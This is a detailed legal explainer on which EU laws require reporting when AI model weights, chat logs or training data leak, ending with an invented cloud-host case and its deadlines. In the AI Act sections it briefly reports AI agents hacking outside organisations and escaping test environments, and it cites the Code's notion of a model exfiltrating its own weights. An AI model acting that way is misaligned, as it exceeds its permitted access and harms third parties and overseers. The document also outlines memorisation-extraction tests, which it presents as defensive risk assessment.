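If a model was trained without personal data, for example on vibrations from wind turbines, it can't contain any, and the EDPB's opinion doesn't apply. But some sensor readings are personal data, such as electricity use that shows when a household is at home, or heart rates from a fitness tracker. A model trained on a million homes to forecast a utility's total demand may retain almost nothing about any one home. But if the utility trains a model that learns a separate set of numbers for each customer, those numbers are a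 profile of that customer, and the utility's customer list links each profile to a named person.

### Can an architecture contain personal data?

An architecture in the strict sense can't contain personal data from training, because engineers choose it before training starts. This is true even if the model later memorises personal data.

Whether the files that come with an architecture contain personal data is less certain. The configuration file for a model that sorts inputs into categories often lists the name of each category. For a face recogniser that opens an office door, those categories may be the employees, so the file would list everyone entitled to enter. A language model's vocabulary can also contain words that refer to particular people, because developers build it from a sample of text. GPT-2's vocabulary, for instance, includes "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent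 Reddit poster.

Training code is the most likely of these to contain personal data. Its version history normally records the name and email address of every engineer who changed it, and a test folder may contain a few real customer records that somebody copied in. A company that loses only its architecture and code should search the files for personal data before concluding that the GDPR doesn't apply.

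## When must a leak be notified under the GDPR?

If a leak exposes personal data, the controller must notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must generally tell the people affected too. A company that loses chat logs or fine-tuning data along with its weights will almost always have to notify. A company that loses only an encrypted copy and still has sole control of the key usually just has to record the breach. A leak of weights alone is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of the people whose data a model has memorised.

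### Is there a personal data breach?

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. An employee who accidentally uploads weights to a public site can therefore cause a breach, as an intruder can, if the weights contain personal data. A leak of only the architecture is normally a security incident but not a personal data breach.

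*Algorithms that Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) argues that it would probably be a data breach if a company passed on a model without a legal basis and somebody then reconstructed people's data from it. Under Article 4(12), unauthorised access is enough, so a breach doesn't require reconstruction.

A breach can also happen while the weights stay on the server. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, advises in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that when somebody extracts personal data from a model, the provider must consider whether this is a breach. Distillation could raise the same question if the collected answers include memorised personal details. The CNIL adds that a breach doesn't necessarily put the provider at fault. For example, an unforeseeable new attack may have disproved the provider's well-documented finding that its model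 was anonymous.

### When is the controller aware?

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) define awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly after the first alert, and does not count as aware during that time. But the investigation must start promptly, and if the controller leaves the alert unexamined, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

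When weights are stolen, the controller has to establish both that somebody accessed the file and that the file contains personal data. It should already know whether the file contains personal data, because the CNIL expects every developer that trains a model on personal data to analyse whether the model is anonymous. A developer that skipped this analysis would struggle to convince an authority that it became aware of the breach only after three weeks of tests following the theft.

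It may take longer to establish that somebody reached the file. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company loses a USB key with unencrypted data. The company can't tell whether anyone has read the data, but it must notify because it has certainly lost control of it. A company with an intruder on its server still has its files, so it must notify only once it is reasonably certain that the intruder had access to them. It can notify earlier, since there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

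### What to tell which authority

The notification must describe the breach and its likely consequences, the measures the controller has taken or plans to take, and, where possible, the types and approximate numbers of people and records involved. It must also name a contact point. A controller that lacks some of this information can send it later, in stages. For example, if a host first finds that an intruder read its billing records and discovers a month later that the intruder also reached models, it can update its notification.

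A company with establishments in several EU countries normally notifies one lead authority, usually that of the country where it has its main establishment. A company with no establishment in the EU must notify the authority of every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed an EU representative. A US developer with no European office and a chatbot trained on web text could therefore have to notify authorities in 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, where the GDPR also applies. NIS2 is more lenient, because a cloud provider's representative puts it under a single state's jurisdiction.

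### How high is the risk?

A controller must notify the authority of a breach unless it can show that a risk to people is unlikely. It has to tell the affected people only if a high risk to them is likely. Both tests consider how badly the breach could harm people and how likely that harm is. The EDPB lists factors such as the sensitivity and volume of the data, how easily someone could identify the people in it, who has it now, and whether the harm would be permanent. It advises controllers to notify if in doubt.

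The guidelines don't discuss AI models, but their examples suggest the following answers:

| What leaked | Notify the authority? | Tell the people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted weights, with the key safe and another copy available | No | No |
| Weights of a chatbot trained on web text | Usually | Only if the memorised data are likely to cause serious harm |
| Weights of a model fine-tuned on patient notes | Yes, unless extraction is very unlikely | Usually |
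| Weights together with chat logs or fine-tuning data | Almost always | Often, depending on the contents |

**Encrypted weights.** The EDPB gives the example of a stolen USB stick holding an encrypted backup. The theft is still a breach, but the controller need not notify anyone if the encryption is state of the art, the decryption key is safe and another copy of the data exists. The same reasoning covers a stolen disk of encrypted weights. It may not cover an intrusion into a server that is running the model, because the server normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. The EDPB makes a similar point about devices that are encrypted when switched off but not on stand-by. The controller must reassess the risk if the decryption key later leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption, because the thief can keep the file for years.

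The duty to notify is clearest when weights leak with chat logs or fine-tuning data, because the thief can read the records without extracting anything from the model. Conversations with a chatbot may reveal an illness, a debt or a password, often alongside an account name. The EDPB considers harm likely if a breach involves data on someone's health, sex life or political opinions. Replacing names with codes may reduce the risk, but doesn't by itself make the records unintelligible. The controller must also notify the authority of a leak of less sensitive logs unless it can explain why a risk is unlikely.

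When only the weights leak, the best argument against notifying is that a web-trained chatbot mostly memorises public information. The EDPB accepts that disclosing data that are already public may create no likely risk. Someone who steals a valuable model also probably wants its abilities rather than the phone numbers in it. The CNIL's other guidance sheet, *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026), notes that attackers may find it easier to steal training data through a software flaw than to infer from a model whose data it was trained on.

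But some of the memorised text may no longer be public, or may never have been. The developer also doesn't know what the thief intends, and it can't recall or correct the copy. Publication of the weights increases the risk, because anyone can then try to extract data from them. The EDPB gives a comparable example of a marketing email that shows every recipient's address to the others. It says notification may not be necessary if the email reveals only a few addresses and nothing sensitive, but may be if there are many recipients or the sender is a psychotherapist. A large chatbot can memorise thousands of addresses and some sensitive details, so its developer should usually notify the authority. The developer will have a good case for not contacting individuals if its tests recover only business contacts and well-known facts.

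Whether a developer must notify a leak can depend on who receives the weights. If the developer sends them to the wrong research partner, and the partner can be trusted to delete them, a risk may be unlikely. In that case, the developer only has to record the breach. It can't rely on an anonymous user of a public forum to delete the weights.

EU legislators may soon raise the threshold for notifying authorities. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, a controller would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor support both changes. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no obligation has changed yet. If the higher threshold becomes law, controllers will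 probably stop notifying data protection authorities of many leaks of web-trained weights, though NIS2 may still require a report.

### How many people are affected?

A hospital that fine-tuned a model on 4,000 patients' notes can give the authority that figure as an upper limit, along with the type of data. A chatbot developer has no comparable list of the people in its training data. There may be hundreds of millions of them, and the model hasn't memorised recoverable data about most of them. The EDPB allows approximate numbers and doesn't accept a missing figure as a reason for delay, but its guidelines give no method for estimating the number in a case like this.

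The developer can estimate the number by sampling. Suppose its training data contain the email addresses of 2 million people. It picks 5,000 of them at random, gives the model the text that came before each address, and finds that the model completes 60 correctly. It then tries 5,000 similar addresses that were not in the training data, and the model guesses 10 correctly. The difference is 50 in 5,000, or 1%, which suggests that the model has memorised the addresses of about 20,000 people. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13,000 to 27,000.

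Even if the model had completed none of the 5,000 addresses, the true number affected could still be around 1,200, because a sample of that size has a 5% chance of containing no cases when the true rate is 0.06%. The developer should also sample people rather than occurrences, since one press office's address may appear thousands of times. As with any extraction test, the result applies only to the attack the developer tried.

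To describe the kinds of people affected, the developer can sort its training data by source, such as news, forums, court records and users' conversations, and test how easily each type can be extracted. The CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks and moving on to harder ones. Once an attack has recovered one type of data, the developer may assume that every other type is just as easy to extract or keep testing. The CNIL's example is a hospital model that outputs public text in response to simple queries but has not yet output any patient records. After a leak, the hospital could cautiously assume in its first notification that patient records are just as easy to extract, and send better estimates later.

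### Individual messages or a public announcement?

Article 34 requires the controller to tell people about a high-risk breach without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours. The message must use plain language to describe what happened, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. It should also advise people on how to protect themselves. The EDPB expects a separate message, such as an email or letter, rather than a paragraph in a newsletter.

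The controller doesn't have to send individual messages in three situations:

1. It had already made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting them.
2. It has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise.
3. Contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. It must then make a public announcement, or do something similar, that informs them equally well.

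The second exception will rarely apply to stolen weights. A developer can take down a public link or change the live model, but neither affects the copies people have already downloaded. The exception might apply if the police seized the only copy before the thief could use it.

The third exception suits models trained on web data. A developer usually has no contact details for the people mentioned in its training data and would have to collect more personal data to find them. It could instead place prominent notices on websites and in newspapers, in the languages of the countries concerned. The EDPB doesn't regard a press release or company blog post alone as sufficient, so a security bulletin like those several AI companies published in 2026 would not be enough.

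This exception shouldn't excuse the developer from contacting people it can easily reach. If it trained the model partly on its own users' conversations, it can email those users and use a public notice for everyone else. The hospital has its patients' addresses, so it should write to all 4,000 of them if the risk is high. It shouldn't write only to those whose notes it managed to extract, because its tests can't reliably show that any other patient's notes are safe from extraction.

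The EDPB also suggests giving people information on request. A developer could let people ask whether its model reproduces their details, but it would have to verify their identities first. Otherwise, a stalker could use the service to look up someone else's address. The developer would also have to explain that a negative answer is not conclusive.

### Does telling people help?

One objection to these duties is that people can do little about a leaked model. Someone whose bank card number leaks can cancel the card, but someone whose medical history leaks can't change it or make the thief delete it from the weights. Even when the developer still controls the model, requests for access, correction or deletion pose "unprecedented difficulties", as the CNIL acknowledges in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*. A public notice that a chatbot may have memorised something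 about almost anyone could just alarm people or lead them to ignore such notices.

The objection is a much weaker argument against notifying the authority, which has powers that individuals lack. It can order the controller to inform people, and the CNIL says it may require a provider to retrain a model or withdraw it. Retraining could stop others from extracting the same data through the live service or from a second leak, though the data would remain in the stolen copy. The authority can also examine how the weights got out.

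People can sometimes act on a specific warning. A user who typed a password into a chatbot can change it. A patient can be suspicious of a caller who seems to know their diagnosis, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may urgently need to know that their address has leaked. The objection is therefore strongest against vague public notices about web-trained models. Article 34 requires a high risk, which rules out many of those notices, but it has no exception for cases where people can do nothing useful with the warning.

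### Who must tell whom?

The controller is responsible for notifying the authority and the people affected, but an AI company can be a controller for one file and a processor for another on the same server.

| Situation | Controller | Processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer trains a model on data it chose, for its own product | Developer | The cloud host, if it has one |
| A developer fine-tunes a model on a customer's records, following the customer's instructions | Customer | Developer |
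| A business sends its users' chats to a hosted model | Usually the business | Host |
| A customer licenses weights and runs them on its own computers | Customer, for its use of that copy | None, unless it uses a host |

The CNIL's *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers* treats a provider as a controller if it fine-tunes a model for its own purposes with a dataset it compiled. A provider that fine-tunes a model only for a particular customer and on that customer's instructions is normally a processor, according to the compliance company GDPR Register. A developer that loses both its own weights and its business customers' chat logs may therefore have to notify the authority about the weights and tell each customer about the logs. Each customer then assesses the risk from its own logs.

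A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay and doesn't need to assess the risk first. A host often can't know whether a customer's weights contain personal data, so it should report any theft of them and let the customer decide. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has informed it. The controller's 72 hours therefore normally start then, not when the host discovers the intrusion, and the people affected may wait much longer than three days to hear about it. The contract can shorten the wait by setting the host a deadline in hours. It can also authorise the host to file the notification for the controller, but the controller remains legally responsible.

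The leak of Notion's chat transcripts from Fireworks shows how long this chain can become. If the GDPR applied and Notion was the controller, its 72 hours would probably have started no earlier than Fireworks' warning of 6 November, a month after Fireworks found the first intrusion. But Notion may itself have been a processor for the companies whose employees wrote the chats. In that case, it would have had to tell those companies, and each would have had to decide whether to notify an authority and its own staff.

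The duty to notify is least settled for licensed weights. When a customer of Mistral leaked the model known as "miqu", Mistral no longer controlled the copy. If such a model contains personal data, the customer must probably notify the authority, as the controller for its own copy. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) discusses models that researchers train on sensitive data in a secure facility and then take elsewhere. It warns that responsibility for a later breach may be unclear if the contract doesn't assign it. A licence should therefore require the customer to tell the developer about a leak, since the developer may be the only one able to work out whose data the model has memorised. If the two are joint controllers, they must agree which of them will notify.

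### The duty to keep a record

Under Article 33(5), the controller must document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't have to notify. The record covers the facts, the effects and the controller's response, and the authority can ask to see it. The EDPB recommends that the controller also record its reasons for not notifying. For leaked weights, this explanation should state which version of the model leaked, which extraction tests the developer ran and the results.

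The developer has to revisit the record as extraction methods improve. The CNIL recommends that providers regularly check whether their models can still be considered anonymous. If a new attack recovers patient notes from weights that leaked two years earlier, the hospital has to reassess the risk and may then have to notify the authority and its patients.

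## Which other EU laws require a report?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention theft, but a voluntary code that many leading developers have signed gives them five days to report stolen weights. Narrower duties apply to high-risk AI systems, to products that contain software and to financial firms. A small company with a specialised model may fall outside all of these laws, as well as NIS2 and the GDPR.

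### Which models does the AI Act's duty cover?

The most important duty for weights applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many products. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the abilities of the most advanced of these models.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because it has a great many users. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

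Engineers commonly estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion. The weight file would be the same size in both cases, so a company can't tell from the stolen file alone whether the duty applies.

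It is less clear whether the duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could therefore argue that its newest model, which may be the one a thief most wants, is exempt. But a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen well before release. The same uncertainty arose in the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

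### Is a theft a serious incident?

Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay", with no number of days. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

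Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

1. a death or serious harm to someone's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

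Copying a weight file usually causes none of these harms by itself. If the thief later uses the model to shut down a power grid, that is the second kind of harm, but the developer may never learn that the thief used its model.

The first half of the definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system to lead to the harm. That is hard to show for most thefts of weights, which start with a stolen password or a badly configured server and leave the AI system working as before. The difficulty remains even if a regulator argues that the theft caused one of the listed harms. Weights are valuable, so their loss might count as serious harm to property. If they contain personal data, the leak might also infringe the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right.

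### The Code of Practice and its five-day deadline

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills much of this gap for companies that sign it. It sets these deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
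| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm or breach. It may miss these deadlines in exceptional circumstances.

The Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. Access therefore counts as exfiltration even without proof of copying. The Code doesn't define "associated assets", which could plausibly include the architecture and training code, at least when the thief takes them together with the weights.

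A signatory that wanted to avoid reporting an ordinary theft could argue that a breach is reportable only if its model's "involvement" led to it, and that "involvement" suggests the model did something, such as hacking a server or copying its own weights. The report's required contents support this reading, since the root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, and there are none when a burglar copies a file.

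The other argument is that, under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. If a serious incident must therefore involve one of the four harms in Article 3(49), the five-day deadline would apply only to thefts that had already caused one of those harms.

Neither argument is very convincing. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately from the harms and expressly includes exfiltration by an outsider. If the drafters had cared only about what a model does, they would have had little reason to mention outsiders. A signatory should therefore report a theft of weights within five days, although a company that refused would have an arguable defence.

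An accidental upload fits the definition of exfiltration less well, because the employee was allowed to open the file and strangers then downloaded it from a public website rather than from secure storage. But exfiltration is only one example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and publishing the secret weights of a frontier model could easily be another. Distillation is a much poorer fit, because the customer never gains access to the weights.

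If the weights leak from a cloud host, the developer still has to report, because it is the provider of the model and the host normally isn't. The host may have its own duties under NIS2.

### What the AI Office learns

The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model concerned and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

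An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and mitigated the systemic risks, even if it never recovers the stolen weights. After a theft, that could mean replacing the compromised credentials and preparing the live service for attacks that the thief has developed on the stolen copy.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

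Authorities can learn more about the danger from these reports than from a NIS2 report. Signatories must give the AI Office their assessment of a model's systemic risks by the time they release the model, so the AI Office can look up what a stolen model can do. The AI Office may not have an assessment if the model is unreleased.

### Who has signed, and what does everyone else owe?

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

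A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to comply with Article 55. It can use other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it has to show that they work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the advantage of signing as a presumption that the company complies, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. But under the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

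The difference could be large for a theft of weights. A non-signatory hasn't promised to report within five days, and it can argue from Article 3(49) that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident. The AI Office might answer that the Code shows what a responsible provider does, but it would be enforcing the Act, whose text supports its position less than the Code does.

Providers have a further grace period, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Act therefore gives the AI Office little power to act if one of these models is stolen before the 2027 deadline.

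### What can the AI Office enforce?

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

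The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

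The AI Office may still not hear of a leak that a company keeps quiet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which people who work with a provider can report violations. This could matter for weights because outsiders may see no trace of a theft. However, the AI Office has limited capacity to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

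The early cases involve what models did to others, not stolen weights, but they show that the reporting threshold is uncertain. OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later, and the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

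### High-risk systems, software products and financial firms

Three other duties can apply to a leak, depending on what the company sells:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident under Article 3(49) | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a final report |
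| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident involving their computer systems | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |

Under **Article 73**, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide on credit, and some medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that an indirect causal link to the harm is enough. However, theft alone isn't on the list of harms. The guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't cover the separate duty in Article 55, so it doesn't settle whether theft alone must be reported for general-purpose models.

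The duty should also have little practical effect for now. According to the European Commission, EU legislators have postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and any remote computing a product needs to work. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Reports go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

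Suppose a company sells a security camera with an image-recognition model stored inside it. If criminals break into customers' cameras through a software flaw and copy the model, the company must report an actively exploited vulnerability. But if a competitor buys a camera and extracts the model from it, that duty doesn't apply, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when someone attacks a system without its owner's permission, and the competitor owns the camera.

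A theft from the manufacturer's own servers counts only if it weakens the product, for example if the thief also took the keys that authenticate software updates. Tampered software therefore fits the law better than stolen weights do. The malicious extension that reached Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 looks more like a severe incident than a model theft would, because it could run harmful code on users' computers.

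**DORA.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial firms. An incident is major if it involves a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to a loss of data. A bank would therefore report an intruder who reached the weights of its fraud-detection model. A criminal could use those weights to find payments that the model doesn't flag. An accidental leak is major only if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000.

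The bank reports to its financial supervisor. It sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification and a final report a month after that. An AI company that supplies the bank does not itself have to report under these rules, though its contract will normally require it to help the bank.

### Leaks that no law requires a company to report

A hypothetical start-up with 30 employees licenses a model for designing proteins. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences. An intruder copies the weights from the start-up's server and takes nothing else.

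NIS2 doesn't cover the start-up because it is too small, and the GDPR's breach rules don't apply because the weights contain no personal data. Training took about 4.2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/240 of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission probably couldn't designate the model as a systemic risk, since it can designate only general-purpose models and this one does a single kind of task. The theft has caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, doesn't weaken any product and doesn't involve a financial firm. None of these laws therefore requires the start-up to report the theft to an authority.

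A company with 300 employees could also be in this position if it only licenses weights and doesn't count as a research organisation under NIS2. Either company may report voluntarily to a CSIRT, and its contracts may require it to warn customers.

For most models of this kind, the case for a new reporting duty is weak. The owner bears nearly all of the loss and can sue the thief, and the public may already be able to download a better model. Reporting would also take up a small company's time when it has the least to spare, and authorities would receive many reports they could do little with.

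The protein model is a harder case, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. If it could help someone design a toxin, an authority would want to know about its theft before anyone used it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a similar argument about US state laws, which mostly require a report only after serious harm. They think developers should have to report model theft even if it has caused no harm, because the government will already know about a disaster when it happens. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest a simple initial notice, with details later and protection for confidential information.

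A similar EU duty could be limited to models with dangerous specialist abilities, which would spare most small companies. But a company would have to test for those abilities to know whether the duty applied. For example, a start-up that designs proteins for medicine may never have checked whether its model can design toxins.

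## How do the deadlines run together in a single leak?

A theft from one hosting company can require six reports to four authorities within six days. The host and its customer each have their own NIS2 deadlines, and the customer may also have to notify a data protection authority and the EU's AI Office. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU has not yet adopted, would let companies file some of these reports together, but not the one to the AI Office.

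### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a cloud host with its main establishment in Belgium stores a model for an Italian developer, which sells API access to it. The developer released the model in 2026 and has signed the Code of Practice. The model has systemic risk under the AI Act, and both companies are large enough to fall under NIS2.

At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, the host's security team confirms that an intruder has copied the complete weights. The intruder also took 50,000 user conversations that the developer had used for fine-tuning, some of them about users' health. The host tells the developer at 13:00. The developer is the controller of the conversations and the host is its processor.

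| Deadline | Who reports | What | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, without undue delay | Host | Notice of the theft | Developer |
| Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | Host | NIS2 early warning | CCB (Belgium) |
| Tuesday 2 February, 13:00 | Developer | NIS2 early warning | ACN (Italy) |
| Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | Host | NIS2 incident notification | CCB |
| Thursday 4 February, 13:00 | Developer | NIS2 incident notification | ACN |
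| Thursday 4 February, 13:00 | Developer | GDPR breach notification | Italy's data protection authority |
| Saturday 6 February | Developer | First serious incident report | AI Office |
| No fixed hour, without undue delay | Developer | Individual messages | Affected users |
| Thursday 4 March | Host and developer | NIS2 final reports | CCB and ACN |
| At least every four weeks until resolved | Developer | Updates | AI Office |

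If the developer sends its NIS2 incident notification early, on Wednesday 3 February, its final report is due on 3 March instead of 4 March. The Code sets the AI Act deadline in days rather than working days, so the developer should plan to file on the Saturday.

### What each company knows when it reports

On Tuesday the host knows which files the intruder copied, but not who the intruder was or whether other customers lost anything. That is enough for the early warning, in which the host reports a suspected crime with possible effects in Italy. The developer can send ACN much the same message.

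By Thursday the host has found the address of the server that received the files, and adds it to its notification. The developer has counted 12,000 users in the conversations and gives that number to the data protection authority. It can't yet say how many other people's details the weights contain, so it promises to send an estimate later. On Saturday the developer gives the AI Office the sequence of events and the evidence it has so far.

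Suppose the host discovers on Friday that the intruder also opened a second customer's folder. It sends the CCB an update and tells the second customer, whose own deadlines start with that notice. It doesn't have to withdraw its earlier reports. Two weeks later, the developer finds that 3,000 of the 12,000 accounts belonged to its own testers and never held real people's data, so it corrects the figure to 9,000. If the host also learns that the intruder first got in ten days before the theft, the deadlines don't change, because they run from awareness rather than from the break-in.

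These corrections are easier if the first reports separate what the company has confirmed from what it hasn't checked. "We have not yet examined other customers' folders" would still be accurate after Friday's discovery. "We have no evidence that other customers are affected" would also be accurate on Tuesday, but it could lead to the same misunderstanding that followed Fireworks' first bulletin.

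The host and the developer may also contradict each other. *Don't tell them now (or at all)* (2021), an article on the GDPR and the directive that preceded NIS2, warns that a cloud provider and its customer can send different accounts of one incident to different authorities. The authorities may then treat it as two incidents. Here the CCB might receive a report about one stolen model while Italy's data protection authority receives one about 12,000 users, with nothing to connect the two reports. The companies can reduce this risk by agreeing on a reference number and naming each other in their reports.

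### If the host is slow to tell the developer

If the host waited until Monday 8 February at 13:00 to tell the developer, the developer's GDPR notification would be due on 11 February instead of 4 February, and its report to the AI Office on 13 February instead of 6 February. The host's own deadlines would stay the same, so the CCB would know about the theft six days before the developer did.

The host would almost certainly have broken its GDPR duty to tell the developer without undue delay. The developer wouldn't be late, but its users would have spent a week unaware that a stranger had their conversations. A 12-hour limit in the contract would have required the host to give notice by 21:00 on the first Monday.

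The notice also has to be specific. If it mentions only "a security event affecting some accounts", the developer can't tell whether its weights have leaked and might reasonably need another day to find out. The developer still has to ask promptly, because an authority is unlikely to let a company postpone its deadlines by ignoring a vague email.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table below keeps everything else in the invented case the same.

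| What changes | Host, NIS2 | Developer, NIS2 | Developer, GDPR | Developer, AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Report | Report | Notify | Report |
| No personal data in the conversations or the weights | Report | Report | No duty | Report |
| The intruder copied only the architecture | Report | Report | Usually no duty | Unclear |
| The host stopped the intruder before they could open any files | Voluntary | Voluntary | No duty | Probably no duty |
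| The developer has no EU establishment | Report | Report in its representative's country | Notify in every country with affected users | Report |

The GDPR duty to notify disappears only if neither the conversations nor the weights contain personal data. If the intruder took only the weights, the developer would usually still have to notify.

The architecture is a customer's file on a cloud service, so the host must report that an intruder copied it. The developer must report the copying too, because the architecture is either a trade secret or data related to its own API service. The duty to report to the AI Office is doubtful because an architecture taken alone may not be one of the Code's "associated assets".

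The attempted theft is a near miss. If the intruder had opened the folder and could have copied the files, the first row would apply to both companies for NIS2.

A developer without an EU establishment has by far the most paperwork. It may have to notify data protection authorities in 30 countries, and Germany alone can require separate submissions to up to 16 federal states, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The total could reach 45 submissions, all due by Thursday at 13:00, which would take 15 hours at 20 minutes each.

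### Would the 2026 templates help?

Authorities have started to agree on common forms. On 26 May 2026 the NIS2 Cooperation Group, which consists of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, agreed on templates for reporting significant incidents. On 10 June the EDPB adopted a template for reporting personal data breaches and opened it for consultation until 5 August.

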